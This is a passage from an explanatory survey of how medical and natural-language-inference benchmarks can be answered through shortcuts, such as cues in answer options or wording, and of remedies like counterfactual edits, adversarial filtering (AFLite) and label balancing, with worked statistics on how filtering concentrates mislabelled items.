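GPT-5-mini made the replacements but refused in three cases involving toxic substances, which left 809 altered items. Mo and colleagues gave these to nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. The models could also answer "uncertain". The instructions defined each label, which those in the original MedEvidence test did not.

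When models were not shown the studies, the replacements made them less likely to match the original label and more likely to answer "uncertain". When models were shown the studies, their answers hardly changed, whether the treatment was a real drug or mustard gas. Instructions to read the studies sceptically helped only a little. Even then, the replacements raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points in every model, and larger models were no more cautious than smaller ones.

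The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the problem. When the replacement was toxic and the studies were present, up to 80% of the responses showed no sign of recognising it. Some responses explained the oddity away, for example by interpreting "SIM card" as a flat, possibly absorbable material. Mo and colleagues also had another model flag implausible evidence beforehand, which made two small models slightly more cautious, but they still tended to follow the studies.

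The result is partly reassuring for PubMedQA. No model can have learned what blirbex does from its training data, so a correct answer about it has to come from the studies or from other clues in the item, such as the outcome or the alternative treatment. The answers changed very little, which suggests that models on this kind of task rely mainly on the text provided rather than on prior knowledge of the drug.

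But the experiment doesn't show how well they read that text. Phrases such as "significantly lower" survived the replacements, so a model that only matched phrases would also have given the original answers. To test for this, a researcher would have to change the results but not the treatment. If atrial fibrillation occurred in 33% of the statin group and 16% of the other group, with the wording changed to match, the correct answer would become "no".

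The experiment also shows that doing well on the benchmark conflicts with being safe to use. PubMedQA rewards a model for accepting whatever the abstract reports, even when the wider literature disagrees, as it does on statins. A doctor who read that heroin improved a patient's condition would suspect an error in the document. Mo and colleagues argue that current models seem to accept evidence however implausible it is. They don't claim that models should always distrust such evidence.

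### What partial-input tests can prove

If a model does well when given only part of each item, that part must contain some cue to the answer. The result doesn't show that a model given the whole item uses the cue, because that model may have learned a better method, whereas the classifier in a partial-input test has nothing else to use. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that look for errors in the records of AI agents, likewise concludes that such a result shows only that a cue exists. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI datasets, goes further and takes it as a sign that models learn to exploit the cue.

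Testing whether a model uses the cue requires a different experiment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) with raising this question for NLI and proposing counterfactuals to answer it. A counterfactual is an edited version of an item, such as one with the same hypothesis but a new premise that changes the correct label. A model that relies on the hypothesis alone will give the same answer to both versions.

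The opposite edit is also useful. *Auditing Failure Attribution* moves one cue and leaves the error in place, so any change in a model's answer must be due to the cue. It also measures accuracy, because a model that depends on a cue may not follow it to its new position. Deleting "significantly lower" from the statin abstract works on the same principle.

A low partial-input score proves even less than a high one. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by planting a code in an NLI dataset. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and chose the pairs so that together they revealed the label:

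| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so if the items consist only of these codes, a classifier that sees just one code word can do no better than chance. A model that sees both can get every item right by memorising nine pairs, without understanding English.

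Real datasets contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on the SNLI hypotheses alone, and its accuracy was 70.1%. When they added the last noun of each premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, and the new classifier solved 15% of the items that the first had got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". No person would see a contradiction between the two, but in the training data, children near cameras were usually smiling.

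The rule that matches "reduce" in the question with "significantly lower" in the abstract is a cue of the same kind. If questions about reducing and increasing a risk were equally common, and so were "lower" and "higher" in the abstracts, neither the question nor the abstract alone would be enough to tell whether the answer was "yes" or "no". A classifier trained only on PubMedQA's questions, or only on its abstracts, could then score no better than the majority baseline, while a model with both could answer correctly by matching words, without comparing any numbers.

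## Can medical exam questions be answered without medical knowledge?

The questions in MedQA and MedMCQA come without an abstract, so a model has to supply the medical knowledge itself. But the answer options may contain clues that help a test-taker who knows nothing about the topic. It is hard to tell how much a model relies on such clues, because its training data probably covered most real diseases and drugs. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with an exam about a fictional organ.

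### The Glianorex

A doctor invented a gland called the Glianorex and wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words. Each model then wrote four-option questions from its own textbook and translated them into French. GPT-4 Turbo produced 264 questions per language and Claude produced 224. Griot and colleagues shuffled the options so that their order would not reveal the correct answer.

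Fourteen models answered the questions without seeing the textbooks, and none could have learned anything about the Glianorex in training. They averaged 63.8%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The average was 65.7% in English and 61.8% in French. GPT-4o did best in English, with about 73%, and even Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, scored about 57%.

Two doctors who had recently taken a part of the US licensing exam tried 100 of the English questions, and each got 27 right. They said they had mostly guessed because the questions were full of invented terms and often tested recall.

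Some questions allow a sensible inference. In one, a 45-year-old man has severe mood swings and tremors. He works night shifts, gets little exercise, eats badly and drinks alcohol. The correct option combines a laboratory test with a food supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, a more regular body clock and stress management. Two of the other options involve surgery or a transplant. A reader who has never heard of the Glianorex can match each bad habit to its remedy. General medical knowledge is little help with another question, about how the organ adjusts its hormones in response to emotion, because all four options describe invented arrangements of blood vessels.

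The experiment therefore shows that models can do well without the knowledge that the questions were meant to test. It does not show that they can pass an exam without any medical knowledge, because the models still had plenty of ordinary medical knowledge.

### What the models relied on

To find out where the points came from, Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the options without the questions. It answered 46.5% correctly, compared with 70.1% on the complete items, so the options alone accounted for nearly half of its lead over chance.

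Answer options can give information away. In the question about the night-shift worker, two of the four options include giving up alcohol. Writing wrong options by altering the right one tends to leave overlaps like this, so a test-taker who sees only the options might reasonably narrow the choice to those two. A model may also guess what the missing question was.

The correct option in that example is also the longest, but length does not seem to explain the overall result. Griot and colleagues found no significant difference in length between the options DeepSeek-V3 chose and those it rejected. They did not report whether correct options were longer than wrong ones, which would have been a more direct check. But the model answered about 70% of complete items correctly, so a strong tendency for correct options to be longer would probably have appeared in their comparison.

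They also read a sample of the model's written reasoning and found three recurring patterns:

- *Invented facts.* The model claimed, for example, that a fictional scan was the best test for a fictional disease. This usually led to a wrong answer.
- *Borrowed medicine.* It assumed that an invented autoimmune disease would have the same genetic risk factors as real ones. This sometimes worked.
- *Exam technique.* It reasoned that highly specific answers are often correct when the others are generic, and once chose an option because it looked the most "constructed".

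The third pattern is the clearest sign of a shortcut, but the model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its answers. Reasoning step by step barely changed its accuracy, which was 70.3% with reasoning and 70.1% when it answered immediately.

Models that did better on MedQA tended to do better on the English Glianorex questions (R² = 0.60). Griot and colleagues suggest that some of the progress on medical benchmarks may come from better pattern recognition. The correlation would also appear if stronger models were better at most tasks, including making sensible inferences about unfamiliar diseases.

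Meerkat-7B is a version of Mistral-7B with extra training on medical multiple-choice questions. It beat Mistral-7B by about five points on the English Glianorex questions, although its training can't have taught it anything about the organ. Practice with the format is a plausible explanation, but a gap of this size on 488 questions could be due to chance, and Meerkat-7B did no better than Mistral-7B in French.

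### Questions written by language models

The experiment's weakness is that language models wrote the questions. These models, like human examiners, had to invent the wrong options. If those options differ consistently from the right ones, other models trained on similar text may use the difference to choose answers. The high scores would then be evidence about machine-written questions but only weak evidence about MedQA, whose questions people wrote.

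Griot and colleagues anticipated this and used two models to generate the questions, so that the result would not depend on one model's quirks. Scores were similar on both sets. GPT-4 Turbo got 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's, so it did not benefit from having written them. This is good evidence that the scores don't come from a model recognising its own style, but GPT-4 Turbo and Claude may write in similar ways.

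The doctors' checks are less reassuring because they measured the quality of the English. The two doctors gave the sample average ratings of 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7, on a scale from "Impossible to understand" to "USMLE level" (the standard of the US licensing exam). A clearly written question could get full marks even if it contained an obvious clue to the answer.

Griot and colleagues also argue that leftover biases are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the doctors did so badly. But the scores show only that the two doctors did not use any clues the questions may have contained. Models can use clues that people overlook, such as the slight association of "for" and "to" with one label in SNLI.

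A later dataset shows that machine-written questions can have a very simple giveaway. Al-Naji, Fazzari and colleagues (2026), in *SurgiQ*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 13,055 four-option questions about surgery, mostly from textbooks. Their instructions prohibited "giveaway wording", and a later filtering step removed questions with obvious verbal cues. They then tested some rules that require no knowledge of surgery:

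| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose the longest option | 40.1% |
| Choose the option with the most distinct words | 36.0% |
| Guess at random | 25.0% |
| Choose the option that shares the most words with the question | 24.5% |
| Choose the shortest option | 21.0% |

Matching words between the question and the options did not help, but choosing the longest option scored 15 points above chance, which can't be luck with this many questions. The best of the 35 models tested scored 68.1%, so the length rule achieved about a third of that model's lead over chance.

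Al-Naji and colleagues conclude that surface cues cannot solve the benchmark, which is true in the sense that no rule based on cues alone came close to the best model. But a model can combine cues with medical knowledge. For example, it can use some knowledge of surgery to rule out two options and then pick the longer of the remaining two.

They attribute the length bias to habits common in expert-written questions. Examiners share these habits, so Gemini may have learned the bias from their questions. If so, the objection to the Glianorex experiment is weaker, because machine-written questions would share at least some flaws with real ones. Measuring how large those flaws are in real exams still requires testing real exam questions.

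### Withholding the options

The simplest test on real questions is to remove the options and have the model write its own answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models this way on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of clinical cases written for licensing exam practice. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each answer matched the recorded one. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost at least 23 percentage points.

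It would be a mistake to attribute the whole fall to lost shortcuts. Some of it is due to lost guesses. Suppose a model can produce the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its multiple-choice score is then

k + (1 − k)/4.

When k is 50.9%, the formula gives 63.2%, so blind guessing accounts for about 12 of the 31 points. The table shows the formula's result for each benchmark.

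| Benchmark | Without options | Expected with blind guessing | Actual score with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59.3% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| MedMCQA | 40.7% | 55.5% | 76.3% |
| MedBullets | 49.6% | 62.2% | 78.0% |
| All questions | 50.9% | 63.2% | 82.3% |

Clues in the options can explain at most the remaining 19 points, and several other causes compete for them.

Some questions can't be answered without their options. One MedMCQA item begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Many statements about that tooth are true, and a model that can't see the options can't know which one the examiner meant. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such questions in, which may be one reason MedMCQA had the largest fall.

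Grading may also have been too strict, because a reasonable answer that differs from the recorded one counts as wrong. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts, including 25 rejections, and agreed with all the rejections. But with only 25 checked, up to about 11% of all rejections could still be mistaken, and correcting that many would add five or six points to the score without answer options. The veterinarian also saw each verdict and its reason first, which makes agreement more likely.

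*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found that a model judge was too lenient. Medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the same 743 written answers, of which the experts accepted 220 and the model 270. The model gave more weight to overlap with the recorded answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the response. Model judges are therefore not always too strict, though this study used a different judge and language.

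Some models may also have reasoned less without the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model processed. Without the options, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, two models specialised in medicine, used only about 180 to 210 tokens per question. That includes the question, which averages 82 words, so they must have written little or no reasoning. They had the two largest falls, 40.0 and 37.6 points. Qwen 3.5 9B had the next largest, 36.8 points, and used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical models depend more on the options, but the models' brief answers could explain the falls equally well.

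Finally, recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, for people as well as models. A doctor who can't remember the name of a rare syndrome but picks it out of a list still knows something about it. Needing the list is a weakness if a hospital wants a program to suggest diagnoses unprompted, but it is not an artefact of how the questions were written.

The study does not measure how the 19 points divide among these causes. Results from Lasik and colleagues hint that careful selection of questions matters. They removed the options only from questions that could stand on their own. Their best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63.1% on these, compared with 75.1% on the full exams with options. This 12-point gap is much smaller than 31 points, but it is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different questions.

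### Removing the right answer

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept the wrong options but replaced the correct one with "none of the other answers", to test whether models reason through medical questions or match familiar patterns. In the MedQA question about the man with chlamydia, the options would then be tuberculosis bacteria, syphilis bacteria, lupus and "none of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis should choose the last option, while one that relies on familiar combinations of symptoms and disease may choose one of the other three.

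Unlike withholding the options, this edit keeps the answer a choice from a list, so it can be scored without a judge. However, many exam questions ask for the *most* appropriate treatment, not the only acceptable one. Once the best option is gone, the second best may be defensible, so a clinician has to check that the remaining options are wrong.

The other complication is that the new option is always correct, so a model that tends to answer "none" will do well regardless of its medical knowledge, and one that has learned to avoid such options will do badly. Lasik and colleagues saw this when they made the same kind of edit to Polish exams. Nearly all the models they tested did much worse on the altered questions, but MediPhi, a small medical model, improved by 3.8 points on the Polish versions, which they traced to its strong preference for "None of the answers is correct". MediPhi lost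 30 points on the English versions.

Mixing altered and unaltered questions would help, because a model could then no longer gain by always choosing "none" or always avoiding it.

Lasik and colleagues also altered questions in which several statements are true. The original options are combinations of statements, so a candidate who is sure about one statement can often eliminate some options. In the altered version, the model has to list every true statement and gets no credit for a partly correct list. Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 77.3% to 47.0% across this and the other changes that kept a fixed answer format. Some of that fall is again because the model makes fewer lucky guesses, since a random list is rarely exactly right.

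### Questions with images

A model might also be able to answer questions about X-rays, scans and photographs without seeing the image. Wang and colleagues combined 7,706 such questions from six datasets and removed parts of them. The table shows the average score for 13 open model configurations, along with scores on MedQA-MM, a subset of 1,000 questions that they selected and edited to reduce shortcuts.

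| What the models saw | All six datasets | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

Removing the image lowered scores on the six datasets by less than 9 points, while removing the question text lowered them by nearly 19. A score of 62.6% is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret medical images. The models did use the images, since they scored higher with them, but the text often describes the patient in enough detail to suggest the diagnosis.

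The answer options also contained clues. Wang and colleagues trained a program on the options, simple features of those options and the name of the dataset. On case questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, it scored 51.7%, about twice the score expected from guessing. This is useful evidence on the Glianorex objection because the questions came from a journal, not from a benchmark builder's language model.

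Wang and colleagues tested whether models use such clues when shown the whole question. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite wrong options in 306 questions whose correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, so that it no longer stood out. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points. It fell by 4.8 points on another 101 questions after the researchers removed cues that only the correct option mentioned, such as a location or direction. It fell by 3.5 points on 101 more after they reworded wrong options that had been easy to dismiss because of words like "always" and "never".

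The pattern of errors in the first experiment supports their explanation. The models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unchanged ones 2.9 points less often. If the editing had just made the questions confusing, the errors should have been spread more evenly. The rewritten options may also have become more medically plausible, so lost cues may not explain the whole fall in accuracy. The questions were also picked for their flaws, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller.

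On MedQA-MM, models given the question and options but no image got only 5.2% right, far below the roughly 20% expected from guessing. Models can do this badly only if something in the text steers them towards wrong answers, probably because the subset's builders favoured difficult questions that seemed to require the image. Adding the question text to the image and options lowered the score from 28.5% to 26.6%.

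Low scores on such a subset may reflect flaws in the benchmark rather than in the models. Wang and colleagues classified 70 errors on MedQA-MM and attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the question or the data. They attributed 15 to failures to understand the image.

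## Does adversarial filtering remove artefacts?

Adversarial filtering removes the items that reference models answer correctly. This removes items that a simple model can answer by a shortcut, even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. The method is attractive in medicine because it takes no expert time. Herlihy and Rudinger tried it on MedNLI, where the doctors' writing habits reveal many of the labels, and it removed most of the clues they could measure. But filtering also tends to keep items whose recorded answer is wrong.

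### From SWAG to AFLite

Adversarial filtering became well known through SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019), two tests in which a system chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene. Language models wrote the wrong continuations, and the builders kept replacing the ones that another model could detect until it no longer could. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) points out two drawbacks of this method. Retraining the detecting model in every round takes a lot of computation, and machine-written text may have a recognisable style.

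Their alternative is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", which works on any finished set of labelled items. They designed it for WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which a system fills the blank in a sentence with one of two names or objects. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers. In a classic pair of this type, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large in one sentence and too small in the other.

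Pairs like this should prevent clues, because almost every word appears once with each answer. But some clues survive in combinations of words. In one WinoGrande pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because it finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A program can answer correctly just by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loves.

AFLite looks for such patterns as follows:

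1. Use a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers that represents its text (an embedding).
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the embeddings of a random part of the items. Do this many times with different random parts.
3. Score each item by how often the classifiers that did not train on it predict its label correctly.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
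5. Repeat with the remaining items. Stop when too few of them reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to the size of one training sample.

The score in step 3 is

score(i) = correct predictions of item i / all predictions of item i,

counting only classifiers that did not train on item i. The classifiers are linear, which means that they multiply each number in the embedding by a weight and add up the results. They can pick up associations between a text and a label but can do very little reasoning of their own.

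For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 items each, removed up to 500 items per round and set the threshold at 0.75. This cut the dataset from about 47,000 items to 12,282. On the filtered test, RoBERTa scored 79.1% when given whole sentences but 50.0%, which is chance, when given only the words next to the blank and after it. People scored 94.0%.

AFLite is not solely responsible for the 50.0%, because crowd workers had already removed questions that could be answered from the words around the blank. A baseline of this kind also tests for only one type of clue. *Back to Square One* (2021), a study of artefacts in tests of this type, says it is "unclear how artifact-free the dataset is" after filtering. The filter also removed one sentence from many of the pairs, leaving the other without the protection that pairing was meant to provide. Sakaguchi and colleagues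 put the share of questions without a partner at about a third, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts it at slightly more than half.

The repetition in step 5 is worthwhile. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) compared AFLite with a single round of filtering by one model, using SNLI, the crowd-written dataset about photo captions. RoBERTa scored 72.1% after the single round, but 62.6% on an equally small set produced by AFLite.

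### MedNLI after filtering

Herlihy and Rudinger ran AFLite on all 14,049 MedNLI pairs. They represented each doctor-written hypothesis by the average of its word embeddings and left out the premises. They kept the WinoGrande settings except for the training size, which they reduced to 5,620. In the first round, each item would therefore get predictions from about 38 of the 64 classifiers, and about 29 of those predictions would have to be correct for the item to be removed.

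They called the removed items "easy" and the remaining ones "difficult". They trained a fastText classifier on the doctors' sentences from the original training set, then tested it on each part.

| Part of the test set | Always the commonest label | Classifier without the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Easy | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Difficult | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The filter removed most of the classifier's advantage, but its score of 0.40 on the difficult subset is still above the 0.33 expected from random guessing. The baseline for other models is therefore 0.40, not 0.33. A model that scored 0.60 on this subset would be 27 points above chance, but a program with no information about the patients could get 7 of those points.

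Four of the 7 points arise because filtering removed more items with some labels than with others, so always choosing the most common label now scores 0.37. The other 3 points could be luck. If the two parts together make up the full test set, the scores imply that only about a tenth of the items, roughly 140, are difficult, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. (The stopping rule should have left at least 5,120 of the 14,049 items, more than a third, so the published figures are not entirely consistent.) But on the validation set the classifier scored 0.46 on the difficult part, compared with 0.35 for always choosing the most common label, so some clues in the doctors' wording probably survived filtering.

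The test was also easy to pass because AFLite removed items that linear classifiers could solve from averaged word embeddings, and fastText is also a linear classifier that averages word embeddings. A different kind of model might find clues that these linear classifiers can't use.

Le Bras and colleagues ran a harder test by filtering SNLI with RoBERTa embeddings, which are much richer than word averages, and then training new models on the remaining examples.

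| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The score without the premise fell by 23.5 points, but the score with both sentences fell by more. The hypothesis alone gave 65% of the full model's lead over chance (taken as one third) on the original data, and 52% on the filtered data. Uneven labels may account for some of this, since the filtered set has many more neutral items than contradictions. Even so, the filter made the test much harder without making it much more dependent on the premise.

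The best evidence for AFLite comes from a training experiment. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of items whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words but don't follow from it. For example, "The nurse called the doctor" doesn't imply "The doctor called the nurse". On items like this, the model scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% after training on all of SNLI and 56.6% after training on a random third. On two other types of item in HANS, it scored 17 to 18 points higher than it did after training on all of SNLI. Removing the predictable items evidently made the model rely less on shared words. On most of the other tests, the filtered data made little difference.

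### Language models as the filter

Builders of medical benchmarks often use a simpler filter, giving complete questions to several existing language models and keeping those that the models tend to get wrong. In *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this filter to eight datasets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. They counted a question as hard if fewer than half of the models answered it correctly, and selected up to 100 hard questions from each dataset or subset, 862 in total.

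On MedQA, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.2% on the full set to 32.2% on the hard set. Some drop was inevitable because Shao and colleagues chose hard questions that most of the models had missed, a circularity they acknowledge. They take the drop as confirmation that the hard questions demand deeper reasoning, but most models can miss a question because it needs several steps of reasoning, because it depends on an obscure fact, or because its recorded answer is wrong.

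Better evidence comes from four medical students, who rated the number of reasoning steps in 180 questions, half from the full datasets and half from the hard subset. They judged that the hard questions needed more steps, and they agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.62). The students also looked for faulty questions, which led to the removal of 21, including five with wrong answers.

This kind of filter targets difficulty rather than artefacts. Herlihy and Rudinger gave AFLite only the doctors' sentences, so any item it could solve had to contain a clue in the wording. With a complete exam question, however, a model may answer correctly by using either a clue or medical knowledge, and the filter removes the question in both cases. The filter also keeps a question with an obvious clue if the models miss it.

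MedXpertQA's builders also used models to screen out easy questions, and the resulting test is hard. When *Medmarks* ran 61 models on 19 tests with checkable answers, MedXpertQA had the lowest average score, about 24%. But it also has a version with medical images, and *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.7% accuracy on that version without the images, when guessing would score 20%. Some of the correct answers may be legitimate inferences from the text, but the score shows that a question can pass a difficulty filter without requiring its image.

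Filtering can even create an artefact. Models that read PubMedQA's abstracts tend to answer the test set's 55 "maybe" questions wrongly, so many of these would qualify as hard. If a hard subset included 100 PubMedQA questions and 50 of them were "maybe" questions, a program that always answered "maybe" would score 50% on those 100, compared with 11% on the full test.

### Why wrong labels survive

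A good model usually gets a mislabelled item "wrong", because it gives the true answer and the recorded answer is something else. The filter therefore keeps the item. Let e be the share of items with wrong labels, a the models' accuracy on sound items, and m the share of mislabelled items that they miss. The share of wrong labels after filtering is

em / [em + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

Suppose 5% of the labels in a set of 1,000 items are wrong, and the models miss 10% of the correctly labelled items and 90% of the mislabelled ones. A filter that keeps only the items the models miss would keep 95 of the 950 correctly labelled items and 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones. The filtered set would then have 140 items, 32% of them mislabelled.

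The problem gets worse as models improve:

| Accuracy on sound items | Sound items left | Mislabelled items left | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 45 | 19% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 98% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

With the strongest filter, most of the questions that seem hardest would be hard only because their reference answers are wrong. A model could then raise its score by making the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data.

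Filtering doesn't always favour wrong labels. In an experiment with artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues flipped the labels of some items that contained planted clues, and AFLite removed most of the mislabelled items, probably because the clues still predicted the recorded labels. A doctor's accidental labelling error comes with no such clue, and a classifier trained on the other items will tend to predict a different label.

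Real datasets fit the calculation better than the artificial dataset does. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered the validation sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, in which five crowd workers had judged each item. Agreement among the workers was consistently high on the items that AFLite removed in its first round and lower on the items it kept. Stronger filtering models left items with even lower agreement. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these items are mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult. Filtering also raised people's error rate on SNLI from 11.9% to 22.2%.

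A better use for the filter may be to choose which items experts recheck. In the 90% example, 45 of the 50 wrong labels end up among 140 items. By rechecking only those items, experts could find most of the errors with about a seventh of the work of checking the whole dataset. Even that may be too much work for experts in medicine, where Herlihy and Rudinger warn that benchmarks which depend on repeated filtering and expert checking will be hard to scale.

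### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. They filtered out questions that leading models could answer, and experts then reviewed the rest.

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to audit the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It concluded that about 29% had answers that the published literature contradicts. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions called "HLE Bio/Chem Gold".

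Scale AI responded with its own audit and a revised paper. It estimated the rate of expert disagreement on these subjects at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to fault a question. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts had to object. If 18% to 29% of the recorded answers are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score only 71% to 82% on this part of the exam.

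The audit's result is consistent with the calculation but can't confirm it, because nobody audited the submissions before the models filtered them. If the models answered 90% of the sound submissions correctly, an error rate of only 4% among all submissions would have risen to 29% after filtering. If they answered only half of the sound ones correctly, the initial rate would have to have been about 18%. Expert review should have lowered the final error rate, but the contributors' search for questions that models fail may have raised it, because a contributor who keeps changing a question until every model misses it may end up with one that has no correct answer.

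### Unfair rankings and lost coverage

A filtered test also underrates the model used to filter it. Suppose two models each get 80% of 500 items right, but their errors are unrelated. Filtering with the first model leaves only the 100 items it missed. It scores 0% on them and the second model scores about 80%, although the two are equally good. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this rewards researchers for building models that are different from the filter model without being better.

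Phang and colleagues measured how filtering affects model rankings with 18 models and four datasets, using each model in turn as the filter. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter was based on the same pretrained model, and none rose. Models showed the same weakness on ANLI, a dataset of items that people wrote to fool particular models. RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on the two rounds aimed at it.

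The rankings of the other models were unstable too. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but after the strongest filter every model scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change a model's rank. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense, better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order depended on the filter.

Filtering can also reduce a benchmark's coverage. Bowman and Dahl point out that it can remove every example of a skill that the filtering model has mastered, even if the skill is essential to the task. Filtering PubMedQA with a strong model would probably remove most of the plain comparisons between a treated group and a control group. A weaker model that can't make such comparisons would then lose few marks, although a hospital would want to know about that weakness.

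There is still a case for filtering once most models score above 90%, because the test then has little room left to measure progress. Phang and colleagues confirm that filtered sets are harder for nearly all models, not just the one used to filter them. They add that some change in model rankings is to be expected when only difficult items remain, and that items on which people disagree can be valuable if the scoring accounts for the disagreement. They suggest filtering with several different models, which might reduce the penalty for any one of them, but the filter would still tend to keep disputed items. Benchmark builders can avoid some of the harm by publishing the full set alongside the filtered one, as Herlihy and Rudinger did by releasing their lists of easy and difficult items.

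### Balancing the answers

A benchmark builder can make the answers equally common wherever a clue might arise, instead of removing the questions a model gets right. Abbasi and colleagues did this for NeuroQA, which has 56,953 questions about three-dimensional brain scans of 12,977 people. A program generated the questions from 203 templates, such as one for whether a lesion is in a certain lobe. In the first version, always choosing the most common answer for each template scored over 80% without using the scans.

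They made four main changes:

- They deleted templates in which one answer made up more than 95% of the total, and thinned out those in which it made up 70% to 95%.
- They kept equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for each template within each source dataset.
- They spread the correct options evenly over the four positions in multiple-choice questions.
- They removed the names of the source datasets from the questions, because a name can reveal which disease the patients are likely to have.

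Accuracy without the scans fell to 44.6%, about 5 points above the 39.5% expected from guessing. On six other medical benchmarks with images, accuracy without the images was 13 to 29 points above guessing. This comparison makes NeuroQA look somewhat better than it should, because its short template questions contain little information about the patient, while exam questions often include a full case history that a doctor would also use.

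Unlike filtering, balancing doesn't depend on which models are available, so it doesn't penalise any of them. It also keeps easy items as well as hard ones. But it removes only the clues that the builder has thought of, whereas AFLite can find patterns like the one in the monkey sentences without anyone describing them. Balancing one feature at a time also leaves clues in combinations of features, as Schwartz and Stanovsky showed with "very good" and "not bad".

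Balancing the labels can also concentrate wrong ones, though less than a strong filter does. Suppose the true answer to a template is "yes" for 90% of patients, and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. Of every 1,000 items, 116 are labelled "no", and 18 of those should be "yes". If the builder keeps all 116 and an equal number of "yes" items, nearly 8% of the balanced set is mislabelled, four times the original rate. Suppose instead that a filter removes every item its model answers as labelled. If the model matches the label on 90% of the correctly labelled items and 10% of the mislabelled ones, the filter would raise the error rate from 2% to about 16%.

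Removing a shortcut also doesn't guarantee that the remaining task is sensible. On NeuroQA's public test set, always giving each template's most common answer scores 49.4%, somewhat more than on the whole collection. The best model that Abbasi and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 47.5% with the scans, and two junior doctors averaged 48.9% on a sample. Some of the recorded answers come from software measurements or clinical assessments that nobody can read off a scan by eye. The low scores therefore show only that the scans did little to help the models answer these questions, not that the models are poor at reading scans.

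### Pairs of nearly identical items

Another alternative is to pair each item with one that differs only in the detail that should decide the answer. Bowman and Dahl recommend contrast sets, a version of this in which experts add edited items to an existing test to correct its artefacts and fill gaps in its coverage. WinoGrande's sentence pairs use the same principle.

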